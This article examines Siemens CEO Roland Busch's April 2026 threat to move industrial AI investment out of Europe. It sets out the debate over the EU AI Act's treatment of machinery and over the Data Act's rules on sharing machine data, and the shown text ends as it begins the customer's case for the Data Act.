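# Siemens CEO Roland Busch's April 2026 threat to move industrial AI investment to the United States and China

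## What Busch said at Hannover Messe in April 2026

On 20 April 2026 Bloomberg published an interview in which Roland Busch, chief executive of the German engineering company Siemens, warned that the company would favour the United States and China for its investments in artificial intelligence unless the European Union changed its technology rules. He gave the interview at Hannover Messe, the annual industrial trade fair in Hanover. Busch argued that two EU laws, the AI Act and the Data Act, wrongly treated factory technology like consumer technology. EU institutions were already negotiating changes to the AI Act, and his remarks quickly became part of that debate.

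Munich-based Siemens is more than 175 years old. It makes the controllers and software that run factories, as well as trains, rail signalling, building systems and electricity grid equipment. For the year to September 2025, Siemens (2025) reported revenue of €78.9 billion, record net income of €10.4 billion and about 318,000 employees. It was also the most valuable company on Germany's stock exchange, worth about €194 billion, according to *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules*, a Bloomberg article reprinted in the Malaysian newspaper The Star.

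Busch's threat gave European politicians reason to worry, partly because of Siemens's size. Siemens also supplies other manufacturers with automation, so its choices about where to develop AI have effects well beyond its own plants. And it belongs to a part of the economy in which Europe can plausibly claim to lead. In a July 2025 television interview reported by Fortune (2025), Busch had described Germany as "sitting on a massive amount of data" from its factories, buildings and engineering offices.

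### Two statements about the money

According to Bloomberg, Busch said Siemens would prioritise the United States and China for AI investment if the EU did not adapt its restrictive regulations. Bloomberg also attributed to him an unconditional claim that most of the company's €1 billion ($1.2 billion) investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden.

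The conditional claim covers AI investment in general, names the United States and China, and makes the outcome depend on the EU. The unconditional claim concerns a particular sum, omits China and reads like a decision already taken. Busch may have meant that the billion was going to the United States under the present rules and that better rules would bring some of it back, which would reconcile the two claims, but Bloomberg did not report him saying so. Bloomberg paraphrased both claims, so nobody outside the interview can tell how firmly he made either. The difference matters to legislators because amending the law might answer a conditional threat but do nothing about money Siemens has already committed.

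Bloomberg's direct quotations from Busch are about the rules and shareholders. Busch said the two laws "miss the mark" and gave two reasons. It was "complete nonsense", he said, "to treat industrial and machine data the same way as personal data". He also argued that by regulating industrial AI like consumer applications, the EU was adding new layers of oversight in areas that already had their own rules. Bloomberg gave the example of the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines, which will require equipment makers to assess and address the risks of autonomous systems.

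Busch also said he could not "explain to my shareholders" why he was putting money into "an environment where I'm being held back". This is a claim about returns on capital. Unlike the two legal complaints, it would require evidence that the rules lower returns in Europe by enough to change where companies invest. Busch offered no such figure in the published interview. He did say that the changes the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 were too limited to ease the burden materially. The day before, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had called in Hanover for looser rules on industrial AI.

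The threat does not seem to have been part of Siemens's official programme. Siemens had scheduled Cedrik Neike, who runs its factory automation and software division, to speak about flexible manufacturing and traceability at its press conference that day. The company's main product release of the day contained nothing about EU regulation. Later accounts therefore rely on Bloomberg's article, and several of them changed what it reported.

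Reuters ran a short notice, *Siemens threatens to skip Europe for AI spending due to rules*, and said it had not verified the report. Its headline is stronger than either claim, since neither involves leaving Europe out altogether. Techzine's *Siemens warns EU regulations are slowing down AI investments* changed the firm conditional to a "risk" of shifting more spending abroad, and "most" of the billion going to the United States to "a substantial portion" going outside Europe. The trade publication All About Industries put Bloomberg's paraphrases in quotation marks, as though Busch had spoken them, and softened "will" to "could". The same article later referred to "Siemens' threat to shift its billion-euro investment to the USA", which combines the two claims and changes most of the money to all of it. Turner's *Are EU AI Regulations Choking Our AI Potential* stayed closer to the original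 and kept the two claims separate.

### Where the €1 billion came from

Siemens first announced the sum on 13 November 2025, at a strategy and results event in Munich. The company said in its press release that it would invest more than €1 billion over the next three years to expand its AI offerings. In the text of his speech at the event, *Siemens enters next stage of growth with its ONE Tech Company program*, Busch (2025) promised more than €1 billion for "our AI capabilities and offerings".

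Busch did not name a location for the money in his speech, and neither did Siemens in its release. Just before the pledge, Busch told the audience that Vasi Philomin, a manager who had recently joined from Amazon's cloud business, was expanding an AI development centre in Seattle, with links to Siemens experts around the world. This is only a hint about where some of the work would happen. Elsewhere in the release, Siemens listed the United States, China and India as its focus countries for growth and promised to keep investing in Europe, especially Germany, but it tied neither remark to the AI billion.

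All About Industries nevertheless wrote that Siemens had "announced investments of one billion euros at home". This is true if "at home" describes where Siemens made the announcement, but in an article about Siemens being drawn away to China and America, most readers will take it to mean where Siemens planned to spend the money, which the company's announcement does not support. Siemens can be said to be moving the billion out of Europe only if the billion, or some known share of it, was originally going there. Siemens announced no such share in November and gave no destination for the money, though Bloomberg reported one in April.

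The sum is also modest by Siemens's standards. In *The next stage of growth*, a speech at the same event, finance chief Thomas (2025) said Siemens had spent €29 billion on research and development over the previous five years, or about €5.8 billion a year. He did not mention the AI programme. A billion euros over three years is roughly €330 million a year, about 6 percent of that average. The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because Siemens did not specify how much of the AI money counts as research and development.

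The programme had already produced a product for sale by the time Busch spoke. In its release from the fair, Siemens (2026) described the Eigen Engineering Agent, which it launched that day, as part of the €1 billion investment.

### What industrial AI is

Industrial AI means AI for designing, running or maintaining machines, factories, power grids, trains and buildings. Before the fair, Busch said in a company statement that it runs "from design and engineering to production and operation". The statement also appears in CIMdata's *Siemens to demonstrate in Hannover how industrial AI is revolutionizing manufacturing* (2026). The term therefore covers systems as different as software that drafts a parts list and a system that steers a robot next to a worker. In his November speech, Busch counted 38 AI offerings at Siemens. One he described was a tool to find the best production path for machine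 tools, which depended on several companies in that industry pooling their data.

The Eigen Engineering Agent is at the engineering end of this range. Most automated production lines run on programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that read sensors and switch motors and valves. Engineers write the code for these controllers, design the screens operators use to watch the line, and configure each device. Many do this in TIA Portal, a Siemens program with more than 600,000 users. The agent connects to TIA Portal and reads a project's code, its settings and how its components relate. Given a task, it breaks the work into steps, writes the code or changes the configuration, and checks and revises the result until it meets the project's requirements. An engineer then reviews it. The agent also answers questions about a project. Siemens gave the example of a new employee at a company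 that builds car production lines, who could ask for every block of code controlling "Station 3" and get the list at once. Siemens said this cut the time newcomers needed to learn a project from weeks to days.

More than 100 companies in 19 countries tried the agent before its release, including an Austrian maker of metal-processing plants, a Chinese builder of production lines for electric vehicles and an American automation firm. Siemens claimed that it completed work two to five times faster than manual methods, with up to 80 percent higher "solution quality" and 50 percent greater engineering efficiency. These are Siemens's own launch figures, and its releases did not explain how it had measured quality. The agent is still a useful example of industrial AI because it works with control code and machine settings rather than the photographs, messages and browsing histories that people usually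 have in mind when they worry about AI and data.

### The two laws and the proposals to change them

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies across the economy and sets stricter requirements for riskier systems. It bans a few practices and imposes light duties or none on most ordinary software. The heaviest product duties apply to high-risk AI systems, whose makers must, among other things, manage risks, keep technical documentation and arrange for human oversight. Factory AI can count as high-risk when it is a safety component, meaning a part that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. An example is a camera system that stops a press when a hand comes too close. The duties for high-risk systems had not yet begun to apply when Busch gave his interview, so he was objecting to a burden that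 companies were preparing for.

The Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, has applied since 12 September 2025. It governs who may obtain and use the data that connected products generate. If a bottling plant leases a filling machine whose sensors record temperature and vibration, the plant is the user, and the manufacturer is usually the data holder because it controls access to the readings. Under the Act, the plant can obtain the readings and have them passed to someone else, such as an independent repair firm. Manufacturers fear that this exposes their trade secrets. Siemens has an interest on both sides, because it sells machines and controls that produce data and also needs data from other companies' machines to train its AI. The EU regulates personal data, meaning data about identifiable people, mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation. Busch did not name a law in his "complete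 nonsense" remark, which Bloomberg printed straight after his criticism of the AI Act and the Data Act together.

The Commission had proposed amending these rules on 19 November 2025, six days after Siemens announced its AI billion. It put forward two "omnibus" proposals, bills that each amend several laws at once. The AI omnibus dealt with the AI Act, and its best-known measure was a delay of up to 16 months for the rules on high-risk systems. The broader data omnibus proposed changing the Data Act and folding other EU data laws into it, simplifying the reporting of cybersecurity incidents, and loosening data protection rules for training AI models.

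Bloomberg described measures from both proposals in one sentence and then reported that Busch found the changes too limited, without making clear which bill he meant. A few days later, Markeviciute (2026) commented on the interview in *Can Europe keep its industrial champions in the AI era*, writing that his complaint could be read in light of the AI omnibus talks then under way, but also in light of the data rules, where the debate was less advanced and had attracted less attention. The AI omnibus became law in July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, while negotiators were still working on the data omnibus in December.

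Busch kept up his criticism after April but changed his argument. In late August 2026 he told the newspaper Welt am Sonntag that regulation must not slow the development of AI, according to trend.at's *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (2026). He said a law such as the AI Act or the Data Act takes perhaps two years to adopt, and AI models may have advanced six or eight times in the meantime. In April he had objected that the EU was regulating factories like consumer services. His August objection was about speed, and it would apply to almost any detailed AI law, including one written specially for factories. He was still warning about European regulation, and marvelling at the pace of innovation in China, in Rhein-Zeitung's *Siemens-Chef zum KI-Wettkampf* (2026), published on 23 November.

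## Siemens's case against the AI Act and the Data Act

Busch gave his objections in Hanover in a few sentences. Two months later, Siemens detailed those about data in *The Data Act* (2026), a 12-page position paper dated 22 June. The company sent it to the German Federal Chancellery a week later, according to its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Digital Omnibus / Änderung der Verordnung (EU) 2023/2854 (Data Act)* (2026). The paper does not cover the AI Act. The detailed argument against that law comes from three German associations representing industry as a whole (BDI), machine builders (VDMA), and electrical and digital firms (ZVEI).

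### Data sharing by contract

Siemens first claimed that businesses already share machine data and need no law to make them. A buyer who wants a machine's readings negotiates for them with the seller, and they write the terms into the contract. Companies also pool data in larger groups. As an example, the paper links to an agreement Siemens signed in September 2025 with machine-tool makers including Grob, Trumpf, Chiron and Heller, the engineering group Voith and a laboratory at RWTH Aachen University. The members agreed to exchange engineering, manufacturing and machine data for generative AI, as a step towards an AI model Siemens is building for industry.

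Business customers also have more bargaining power than consumers. Someone buying a smart thermostat has to accept the maker's terms or do without, while a carmaker ordering robots can bring lawyers, compare suppliers and make access to the data a condition of the purchase. Siemens wrote that business markets lack the imbalance of consumer markets, where a provider may dominate an individual customer. If so, the Data Act gives business customers little they could not have negotiated themselves, and mostly shifts bargaining power from the manufacturer to the user.

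Siemens says the Data Act hurts manufacturers by making them hand data over to others and ask permission before using the same data themselves.

Handing data over can expose trade secrets, because a machine's readings may reveal how its maker designed it. BDI (2026) warned in its own paper on the data omnibus that a recipient could combine detailed data with other information and infer algorithms or processes. A manufacturer may refuse a request only in exceptional circumstances, and it must show that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage, explain this to the user in writing and notify a public authority. Siemens called such conditions "practically impossible" to meet. In the data omnibus the Commission proposed a second ground for refusal, a high risk that the secret would reach companies in countries with weaker legal protection, or companies controlled by firms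 from those countries. Siemens and BDI both found this insufficient, because the manufacturer would still have to prove the danger in advance and could not undo the harm once a competitor had learned the secret. BDI's February paper and Siemens's June paper share several almost identical sentences on this point, so they are better read as one argument than as two independent ones.

The permission problem affects AI more directly, because the Data Act lets a manufacturer use non-personal product data only on the basis of a contract with the user. For example, a company that has sold the same compressor to 300 plants and wants to train a model to predict breakdowns needs a suitable clause in its contracts with all 300. If the 40 plants with the dustiest air refuse, the training data will leave out the machines most likely to fail. Siemens warned of training datasets fragmented by "holdouts"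 and of the legal cost of negotiating each clause.

Siemens then compared European manufacturers with their rivals abroad, who in its words "freely use collected product data to train AI models". Some of the data that European companies must hand over could also end up with those rivals, who would owe nothing in return. Siemens asked why a company would invest heavily in industrial AI if competitors could obtain the resulting data through the Data Act. It predicted less research and development and warned that companies might design products to share less data, which would defeat the Act's purpose.

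In the paper, Siemens went further than Busch's "complete nonsense" remark in April by writing that the Act treats product data "even stricter than personal data". It did not explain the comparison, but it was probably referring to the need for a contract with every user.

### Trains, buildings and customised software

Siemens grouped its complaints into four "use cases". The first two, on innovation and trade secrets, mostly apply the general argument above to machinery, robotics, smart grids, railways and building automation. The other two describe more specific problems.

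One of Siemens's objections to the Data Act concerns sensors. A modern train or large building needs thousands of them, for example to adjust heating or to spot a part that is wearing out. According to Siemens, the Act obliges a company to check continuously, for each sensor signal, how the product captures it, what metadata a user would need to understand it, whether the Act covers it, and how to give access securely. The company must also separate personal from non-personal data. Readings from a motor bearing are presumably easy to classify, but readings that show whether someone is in an office may not be. Siemens multiplied these checks across tens of thousands of products and arrived at "millions of discrete reviews", which would occupy engineers, cybersecurity specialists and lawyers. It expected companies to fit fewer sensors as a result, making trains and buildings less efficient.

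The last use case concerns software as a service, which a supplier runs on its own or rented servers and customers use over the internet. A separate chapter of the Data Act gives customers of "data processing services" the right to switch providers, so that cloud companies cannot lock them in. Siemens accepted that this may work for renting raw computing power, where one provider's servers can replace another's. It argued that industrial software is different because suppliers often adapt it to a single customer and connect it closely to that customer's plant. The supplier pays for much of this work upfront and recovers the money over a long contract. If the customer can leave at short notice, the supplier may never recover it, and will hesitate to take on another such project.

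Siemens also complained that the Data Act defines a data processing service too loosely for companies to know which of their products it covers. The Commission had issued guidance that the switching rules cover only services a provider can set up quickly and with minimal effort. Siemens agreed, but wanted this limit written into the law because the guidance is not binding.

### What Siemens asked for

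Siemens's main demand was that the Data Act's chapters on sharing product data and switching cloud providers stop applying between businesses. Companies would then settle both matters by contract, while consumers would keep their rights under the Act in these areas.

Siemens also drafted narrower amendments in an annex, which would matter if legislators kept business dealings within the Act. The table compares the main ones with the rules under the Commission's November 2025 proposal.

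| Subject | Under the Commission's proposal | Siemens's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's own use of non-personal product data | Only under a contract with the user | A right to use the data without needing such a contract |
| Trade secrets | Disclosure required, with refusal only in exceptional cases that the manufacturer must prove | No disclosure of secrets, or of data that would reveal them, unless both sides have agreed and put in place confidentiality measures |
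| Price of access for the user | Free | Fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which allow a charge |
| Customised software services | Exempt from most switching rules if the contract dates from 12 September 2025 or earlier | Exempt whatever the date of the contract |
| Other older software contracts | Exempt from most switching rules only if the provider is a small or medium-sized company or slightly larger | Exempt whatever the provider's size |

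The change in the first row would help AI training most. A compressor maker would no longer need a contract clause from each of its 300 customers. Siemens also wanted manufacturers to be allowed to share non-personal product data with third parties for legitimate commercial purposes. The trade-secret amendment would reverse the current burden of proof by letting a manufacturer withhold a secret without first proving that disclosure would cause serious damage.

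Siemens also saw no need for manufacturers to send data directly to third parties at a user's request. A factory that wants an independent repair firm to have its readings can already obtain them and pass them on, so in Siemens's view sending them directly only adds contracts and technical work with companies that are not its customers. Siemens wanted a further exemption from the switching rules for contracts supplied by the customer, as in public tenders, or negotiated individually.

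BDI again asked for much the same on trade secrets, but added that if legislators would not exempt secrets altogether, a manufacturer should at least be able to refuse disclosure where it could reasonably expect to lose confidentiality or control. Other industries broadly agreed. ZVEI and 29 other associations, from makers of household appliances to drug companies, objected in *Europe should not rush weak solutions and miss out on real simplification* (2026), an 11 June letter to member states, that the Data Act forces businesses to give sensitive operational data to competitors. They asked for support for voluntary sharing instead.

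### "Double regulation" under the AI Act

German associations call the extra layer of oversight that Busch complained about *Doppelregulierung*, or double regulation. It arises from the AI Act's Annex I, which divides products into two lists. Products in Section A, which at the time of the April interview included machinery, medical devices and radio equipment, had to meet both their own safety law and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. For products in Section B, such as cars, legislators instead write AI requirements into the existing product law, and the manufacturer follows only that law.

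ZVEI's question-and-answer paper of 30 April, *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026), gave the fullest account of what this would mean in practice. Before selling a robot in the EU, its maker must show that it meets the law through a procedure called a conformity assessment. ZVEI argued that a robot with high-risk AI would need two assessments, one under machinery law and one under the AI Act, although they overlap considerably.

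The AI Act addresses this by letting a manufacturer fold the AI checks into its existing procedure, but ZVEI replied that a combined procedure still leaves the overlapping duties in place. It also saw two practical obstacles. Manufacturers can often certify their own products if they follow harmonised standards, technical specifications that the EU recognises as a way to comply, but most of these standards did not yet exist for AI. Without them, a manufacturer has to use a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, and many notified bodies were not yet approved to work under the AI Act. More companies would therefore depend on a small number of assessors, and they would wait longer and pay more without their machines necessarily becoming safer.

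Such costs also affect industrial products more than consumer ones, because a maker of specialised machines may sell only a few dozen, while an app company can spread the cost of an assessment over millions of copies. ZVEI argued that the fixed cost of compliance could make industrial AI unattractive to develop.

ZVEI proposed moving every Section A product to Section B. It said this was not deregulation ("keine Deregulierung") because the high-risk classification and the relevant duties would remain, but manufacturers would meet those duties through a single procedure under their own product law. ZVEI said 48 industry associations supported the idea.

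A year earlier, ZVEI had offered less reassurance. ZVEI (2025) wanted Section A products exempted from the AI Act, and envisaged AI-specific requirements only where necessary. It wrote that the Act did little for health and safety because existing product law already protected people whether or not a machine used AI. In *Potenzial Industrieller KI entfesseln, Doppelregulierung abbauen* (2025), published that July, it added that industry had used AI methods for decades, and that this set industrial AI apart from AI in previously unregulated fields. These claims are stronger than the one about duplicate paperwork, because if existing law already makes AI in machines safe, there is little reason to copy the AI Act's requirements into it.

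In a statement published during the AI omnibus negotiations, Hartmut Rauen, deputy executive director of the machine builders' association VDMA, also said that machine safety was "already strictly regulated – including the use of AI". He thought legislators could simplify the rules without opening loopholes. VDMA had, however, supported harmonised AI rules across the EU as an alternative to a patchwork of national ones in its lobby register entry, *AI Act* (2024).

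In a short position paper on the AI omnibus, VDMA asked that at least the Machinery Regulation move to Section B. Failing that, it proposed a rule from machinery law that would give a more specific product law precedence over the AI Act wherever it already covered the same risk. It also wanted a narrower definition of "safety component", a term that can make factory AI high-risk. The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation define it differently, and ZVEI had complained in 2025 that many companies had to spend considerable effort working out whether the high-risk rules applied to them. Under VDMA's wording, a part would perform a safety function only if its purpose was to reduce risks to people and the machine could run without it or with an ordinary part in its place. A camera that stops a press when a hand comes near would still meet this test, but software that the press needs in order to run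 would not, although it could still count as a safety component if its failure endangered someone. VDMA preferred the original law to a muddled compromise.

BDI also wanted to merge the two sections, but it put more emphasis on giving companies time to comply. BDI (2026) expected companies to depend on up to 35 harmonised standards and estimated that a company needs at least 12 months to implement just one. It therefore asked for a 24-month delay to all the high-risk requirements, longer than the Commission had proposed. It also wanted to prevent officials from writing sector-specific AI rules stricter than the AI Act.

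BDI's paper also contains the written argument closest to Busch's remark about consumer applications. The AI Act requires some providers and users of AI to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at AI-generated material. BDI argued that factories do not need such notices because professional operators already get this information from contracts and technical documentation. It asked legislators to say explicitly that consumer-facing duties do not apply to purely business uses.

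### Busch's demands from 2025 to November 2026

Siemens was lobbying on both laws well before Busch's threat. In June 2024, more than a year before the Data Act began to apply, it registered its aims for that law in *Änderungen an der Verordnung über harmonisierte Vorschriften für einen fairen Datenzugang* (2024): comprehensive protection of trade secrets and voluntary, sector-specific data exchange. In a milder entry from the same day, *Innovationsfreundliche Umsetzung des EU AI Act* (2024), Siemens asked for the EU to implement the AI Act in a way friendly to innovation and business.

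By July 2025 Busch wanted the AI Act itself revised. He and Christian Klein, chief executive of the German software company SAP, gave a joint interview to the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, which BusinessToday's *Siemens And SAP Chiefs Slam EU AI Laws For Hampering Innovation* (2025) reported in English. Busch called the AI Act "one of the key reasons why Europe is falling behind" and the Data Act "toxic" for digital business models. He thought Europe had the resources it needed but could not get at them. According to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*, he said Europe was sitting on "a treasure trove of data" and did not currently lack computing capacity. Klein warned against simply copying the United States.

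About two weeks after the Hanover interview, Busch signed a more diplomatic newspaper article with the heads of ASML, Airbus, Ericsson, Mistral AI, Nokia and SAP, following a meeting with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission. According to The Star's *Top European tech CEOs call for easier AI rules* (2026), they complained that Europe was still debating regulation while others had moved on to using AI in robots and other physical systems. They also asked for a stronger industrial policy and for merger rules that would let European companies grow. In the text, which ASML published as *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet co-signed opinion piece with European technology companies*, the signatories said they stood ready to help develop and scale new technologies, including industrial AI, "in Europe and for the world", a commitment somewhat at odds with Busch's threat.

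Busch thought a law takes two years to adopt, and in August he told Welt am Sonntag that technology has often gone in a different direction by the time a regulation takes effect. "We always lag behind", he said, according to trend.at's report of the German interview. He also opposed broad EU tariffs on China, saying that Chinese companies were very capable and quick to adopt AI, and that Europe should take care not to shelter its own lack of competitiveness.

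The AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer applied directly to machinery by the time Busch spoke to the German news agency dpa for an interview published on 23 November. He nevertheless called overregulation, particularly at European level, "nach wie vor das größte Hemmnis" (still the biggest obstacle). In the version printed by the Pforzheimer Zeitung, he called for a "basic correction" from the EU on data. He said that manufacturers must be able to use the data from their products and that trade secrets need effective protection. Both demands were in the June paper, and the demand for trade secret protection had been in Siemens's register entry since 2024.

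He did not think industrial AI needed much public money, because German companies would develop it themselves with data they already had. He did want a truly single European market with common rules, because a company launching a new technology or platform, he said, has to comply with different rules in 27 countries. Since all 27 might never agree, he saw hope in "enhanced cooperation", an EU procedure that allows nine or more member states to adopt common rules and lets the others join later.

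## The case for keeping factory AI and machine data under EU-wide rules

Like Busch, many opponents of German industry's position on the AI Act wanted EU-wide rules, but they thought the Act already provided them. They warned that moving products out of the Act's direct requirements would replace one law on AI in products with about twelve.

### One AI law or twelve

Press reports in April 2026 named ten member states that opposed the move: Austria, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain. On 5 May, Agence Europe's *‘AI omnibus’* (2026) listed six of those ten, plus Hungary. It quoted Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, as saying his country was "in favour of simplification, but not deregulation".

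A different group of ten states had lobbied the EU in February. It included Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, and it asked the EU to clarify how the AI Act overlaps with machinery law and to set more realistic deadlines, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. Spain belonged to both groups. Its positions are compatible, since a government can want a clearer link between two laws without wanting machinery removed from one of them.

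Late in 2025, Denmark was pushing for a sweeping overhaul of the AI Act while Germany warned against altering its structure, according to Tech Policy Press' *What's Driving the EU's AI Act Shakeup*. By 30 April 2026, however, a German state secretary, Markus Richter, was recommending moving industrial rules out of Section A and leaving the rest there. His government was divided, and the Social Democrats, Merz's coalition partner, had urged German members of the European Parliament to oppose changes that would weaken the Act's framework, according to CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*.

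Denmark, Slovenia and Spain, three of the ten, explained their objection in an undated discussion paper, *Simplification Without Deregulation*. Their first worry was fragmentation. Section A covered twelve product laws, including those on machinery, medical devices, lifts, toys and cable cars. If all twelve moved to Section B, legislators would have to write AI requirements into each one. Suppose a company makes a camera module that detects people, and its customers build it into robots, lifts and cable cars. Under the AI Act, the company can work from one set of requirements for high-risk AI. After the move, it might face three sets, with different wording and starting dates.

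The same problem would affect technical standards. Europe's standards bodies were writing AI standards for use in every sector, so that a company could demonstrate compliance once, whatever it sold. One standard, on quality management, had already reached public consultation. The Commission had justified the AI omnibus partly on the grounds that these standards were late. Denmark, Slovenia and Spain thought it ironic that the remedy might now be to start again, sector by sector, "reproducing and multiplying the very delays" the omnibus was supposed to address.

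This argument is strongest against the European Parliament's proposal, which would have moved all twelve laws. It is weaker against moving only machinery, which was VDMA's minimum demand and close to what Richter recommended. Moving machinery would add one more separate regime to the several that the AI Act already allows, such as those for cars and aircraft in Section B.

The three governments' second objection applies even if only one law moves. Section B contains products such as aircraft, which a public authority typically has to approve before sale. Section A relies more on standards and independent assessors, and leaves full legal responsibility with the company. Moving machinery to Section B would therefore group it with closely supervised products without supervising it as closely. Several AI Act duties would also "simply cease to apply", including quality management, incident reporting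 and monitoring a product after its sale.

ZVEI, by contrast, had said that the duties would remain and that the move was not deregulation. Both descriptions can be accurate, because ZVEI was describing the result once legislators had written the duties into product law, while the three governments were describing the period before that.

They also rejected a compromise under which a company would satisfy the AI Act whenever a product law pursued "the same objectives". VDMA's fallback proposal was similar, though it referred to laws covering the same risk. Two laws can both aim at safe products and require very different things, the three governments argued, and companies would look for the least demanding route. As evidence they compared quality management under the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act:

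| Subject | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Data used to build the system | Not specified | Managed throughout its life cycle |
| After sale | Register of complaints | Monitoring system linked to quality management |
| When something goes wrong | Immediate corrective action | Also a procedure for reporting serious incidents |
| Activity covered | Manufacturing | Development of the AI system |

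The comparison supports their point about data and incidents. They had also promised to compare human oversight and protection against deliberate attacks on AI systems, but their table covers neither. Their claim that no sectoral law was designed to address AI-specific human oversight is too broad for machinery, because the Machinery Regulation contains some rules for machines that learn.

Opponents also disputed the economic argument. In *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026), an open letter of 11 March, the TÜV association of German testing companies, its competitor DEKRA, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and six other organisations argued that sectoral rules would create more bureaucracy, especially for start-ups and smaller firms. Like Busch, they mentioned competition with the United States and China, but concluded that Europe needed uniform standards that companies could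 use at scale and that might spread through global supply chains. When industry leaders appealed for a change of course, the TÜV association warned again that a retreat into sectoral rules would weaken Europe as an industrial location, according to heise online's *Wake-up call from industry*.

### Harm that machine-safety law might miss

Much of this argument depends on whether product law already deals with AI. The most detailed study of this question is *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) by TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of five TÜV companies. It found no AI-specific requirements in eleven of the twelve areas of product law in Section A. The preamble of the new toy regulation states that toys containing AI must comply with the AI Act.

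The exception was machinery, the area that matters most to Siemens. The Machinery Regulation sets requirements for machines that operate with some autonomy and whose behaviour or logic develops by itself. Their makers must consider the risks this creates, keep the machine within set limits, record safety-related decisions and make it possible to correct the system. The regulation also has some rules for autonomous mobile machines. TÜV AI.Lab objected that these provisions leave out stationary machines whose AI has finished learning before sale, a type it considered especially common in practice.

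The camera that stops a press when a hand comes too close could easily be such a system. The press manufacturer would still have to build a safe machine, because general safety requirements apply whatever technology it uses. But no AI-specific rule in machinery law would require the manufacturer to check, for example, whether the training images included enough hands in dark gloves.

VDMA would reply that existing safety law is enough, and a manufacturer that tests its press thoroughly might well discover the problem with gloves. TÜV AI.Lab argues for going further because AI is harder to test than ordinary software. It can fail badly after a small change in its input, and its behaviour may change after an update. If so, checking the finished machine is not enough, and the law should also cover how the manufacturer chose its data and how people supervise the system. This seems to me the best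 argument for AI-specific duties in factories, although it does not settle which law should contain them.

TÜV AI.Lab also estimated that a gap would last five to ten years, since legislators could finish sectoral rules in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest and the rules would apply from the early to mid-2030s. In the worst case there would be no new rules, because Parliament's proposal did not oblige anyone to write them. The TÜV companies have a commercial interest here, since they earn money by testing and certifying products. Their reading of the twelve areas is easy to check against the laws, but the forecast is more a matter of judgement. It was also based on a slower route for machinery than legislators eventually chose.

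The trade union federation industriAll Europe warned that the change would exempt AI safety components in machinery and protective equipment from the Act. It was writing on behalf of seven million workers in mining, manufacturing and energy in *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026), a letter of 6 May to one of Parliament's lead negotiators. Workers already face complex machines and intense pressure to produce, and the federation thought AI would bring new risks, particularly where companies do not involve workers in design or risk assessment.

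In Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers*, officials of the European Trade Union Confederation later described a hypothetical forklift with an AI system that brakes when it detects a likely collision. A worker steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the driver brakes just in time. Nobody can tell whether the fault was in the sensors, the training data or the AI system, because the system kept no record. The example fits the gap that TÜV AI.Lab described, because a forklift with a human driver and a fixed AI model would probably fall outside the Machinery Regulation's rules for both self-developing and autonomous mobile machines.

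The confederation used the same forklift example to argue against narrowing the definition of a safety component. The example is less convincing here, at least against VDMA's wording, because the brake exists to reduce risk and the forklift can run without it, so the brake would still qualify as a safety component. Software that both steers a driverless truck and keeps it away from people would be harder to classify.

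IndustriAll thought the option of a combined assessment already prevented duplicate work. It asked what evidence showed that the AI Act placed a disproportionate burden on machine builders, and whether the Commission had assessed how the move would affect workers' safety. Both sides could reasonably be asked such questions, since the unions had offered a scenario and the associations had mostly described procedure. A Siemens spokesperson told Politico that reform had to deliver on the promise of "stopping double regulation", a remark repeated in IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

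After legislators took machinery out of Section A, the unions turned to what would replace the old duties. The Commission has until August 2028 to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers can use AI Act standards in the meantime, but the confederation objected that standards "cannot replace the law", because they explain how to meet a legal duty and cannot create one. It called the wait a two-year limbo, which is somewhat misleading because legislators had also postponed the high-risk duties for other products to August 2028, so machinery would probably not have had them sooner. The new requirements must also reflect the main AI Act duties, according to an official note from Northern Ireland (Department for the Economy, 2026). A real gap would open if the Commission were late or its rules took effect later than those for other products.

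The confederation also addressed an argument Busch would make later that August, that AI changes faster than legislators can act. It accepted that AI changes quickly, but wanted safety laws that the EU could update quickly.

Strict rules also had support from KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, which represents employers as well as workers, federal and state governments and accident insurers. Its *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung im Hinblick auf die Vereinfachung der Umsetzung* (2026) asked for the AI Act to keep strict requirements, so that manufacturers design machines to be safe before relying on workers' training or protective equipment. KAN welcomed combining the AI and product assessments but opposed delaying the rules for products until August 2028, because companies in these sectors already had experience with EU product law and had known about the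 AI Act since 2024. BDI had wanted a longer delay.

Consumer groups made a broader case, only part of which concerns factories. *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC and three other groups, argued that there was nothing to streamline because product laws and the AI Act had "no equivalence to begin with". The harms it described were to patients and to children with AI toys. These are good reasons against moving all twelve laws, but they have little bearing on a robot in a car plant. *Joint Open Letter AI Omnibus Annex I* (2026) included industrial systems in its warning of a loophole.

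BEUC welcomed keeping medical devices and toys in the Act but regretted the treatment of machinery (*AI Omnibus risks creating dangerous regulatory loopholes and weakening consumer protection*, 2026). In July it still expected gaps, writing in *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* that the sectoral rules "were not designed with AI risks in mind".

### The customer's case for the Data Act

Siemens described the Data Act mainly from the machine maker's position. But the customer pays to buy or lease the machine, and the customer's own production generates the readings.

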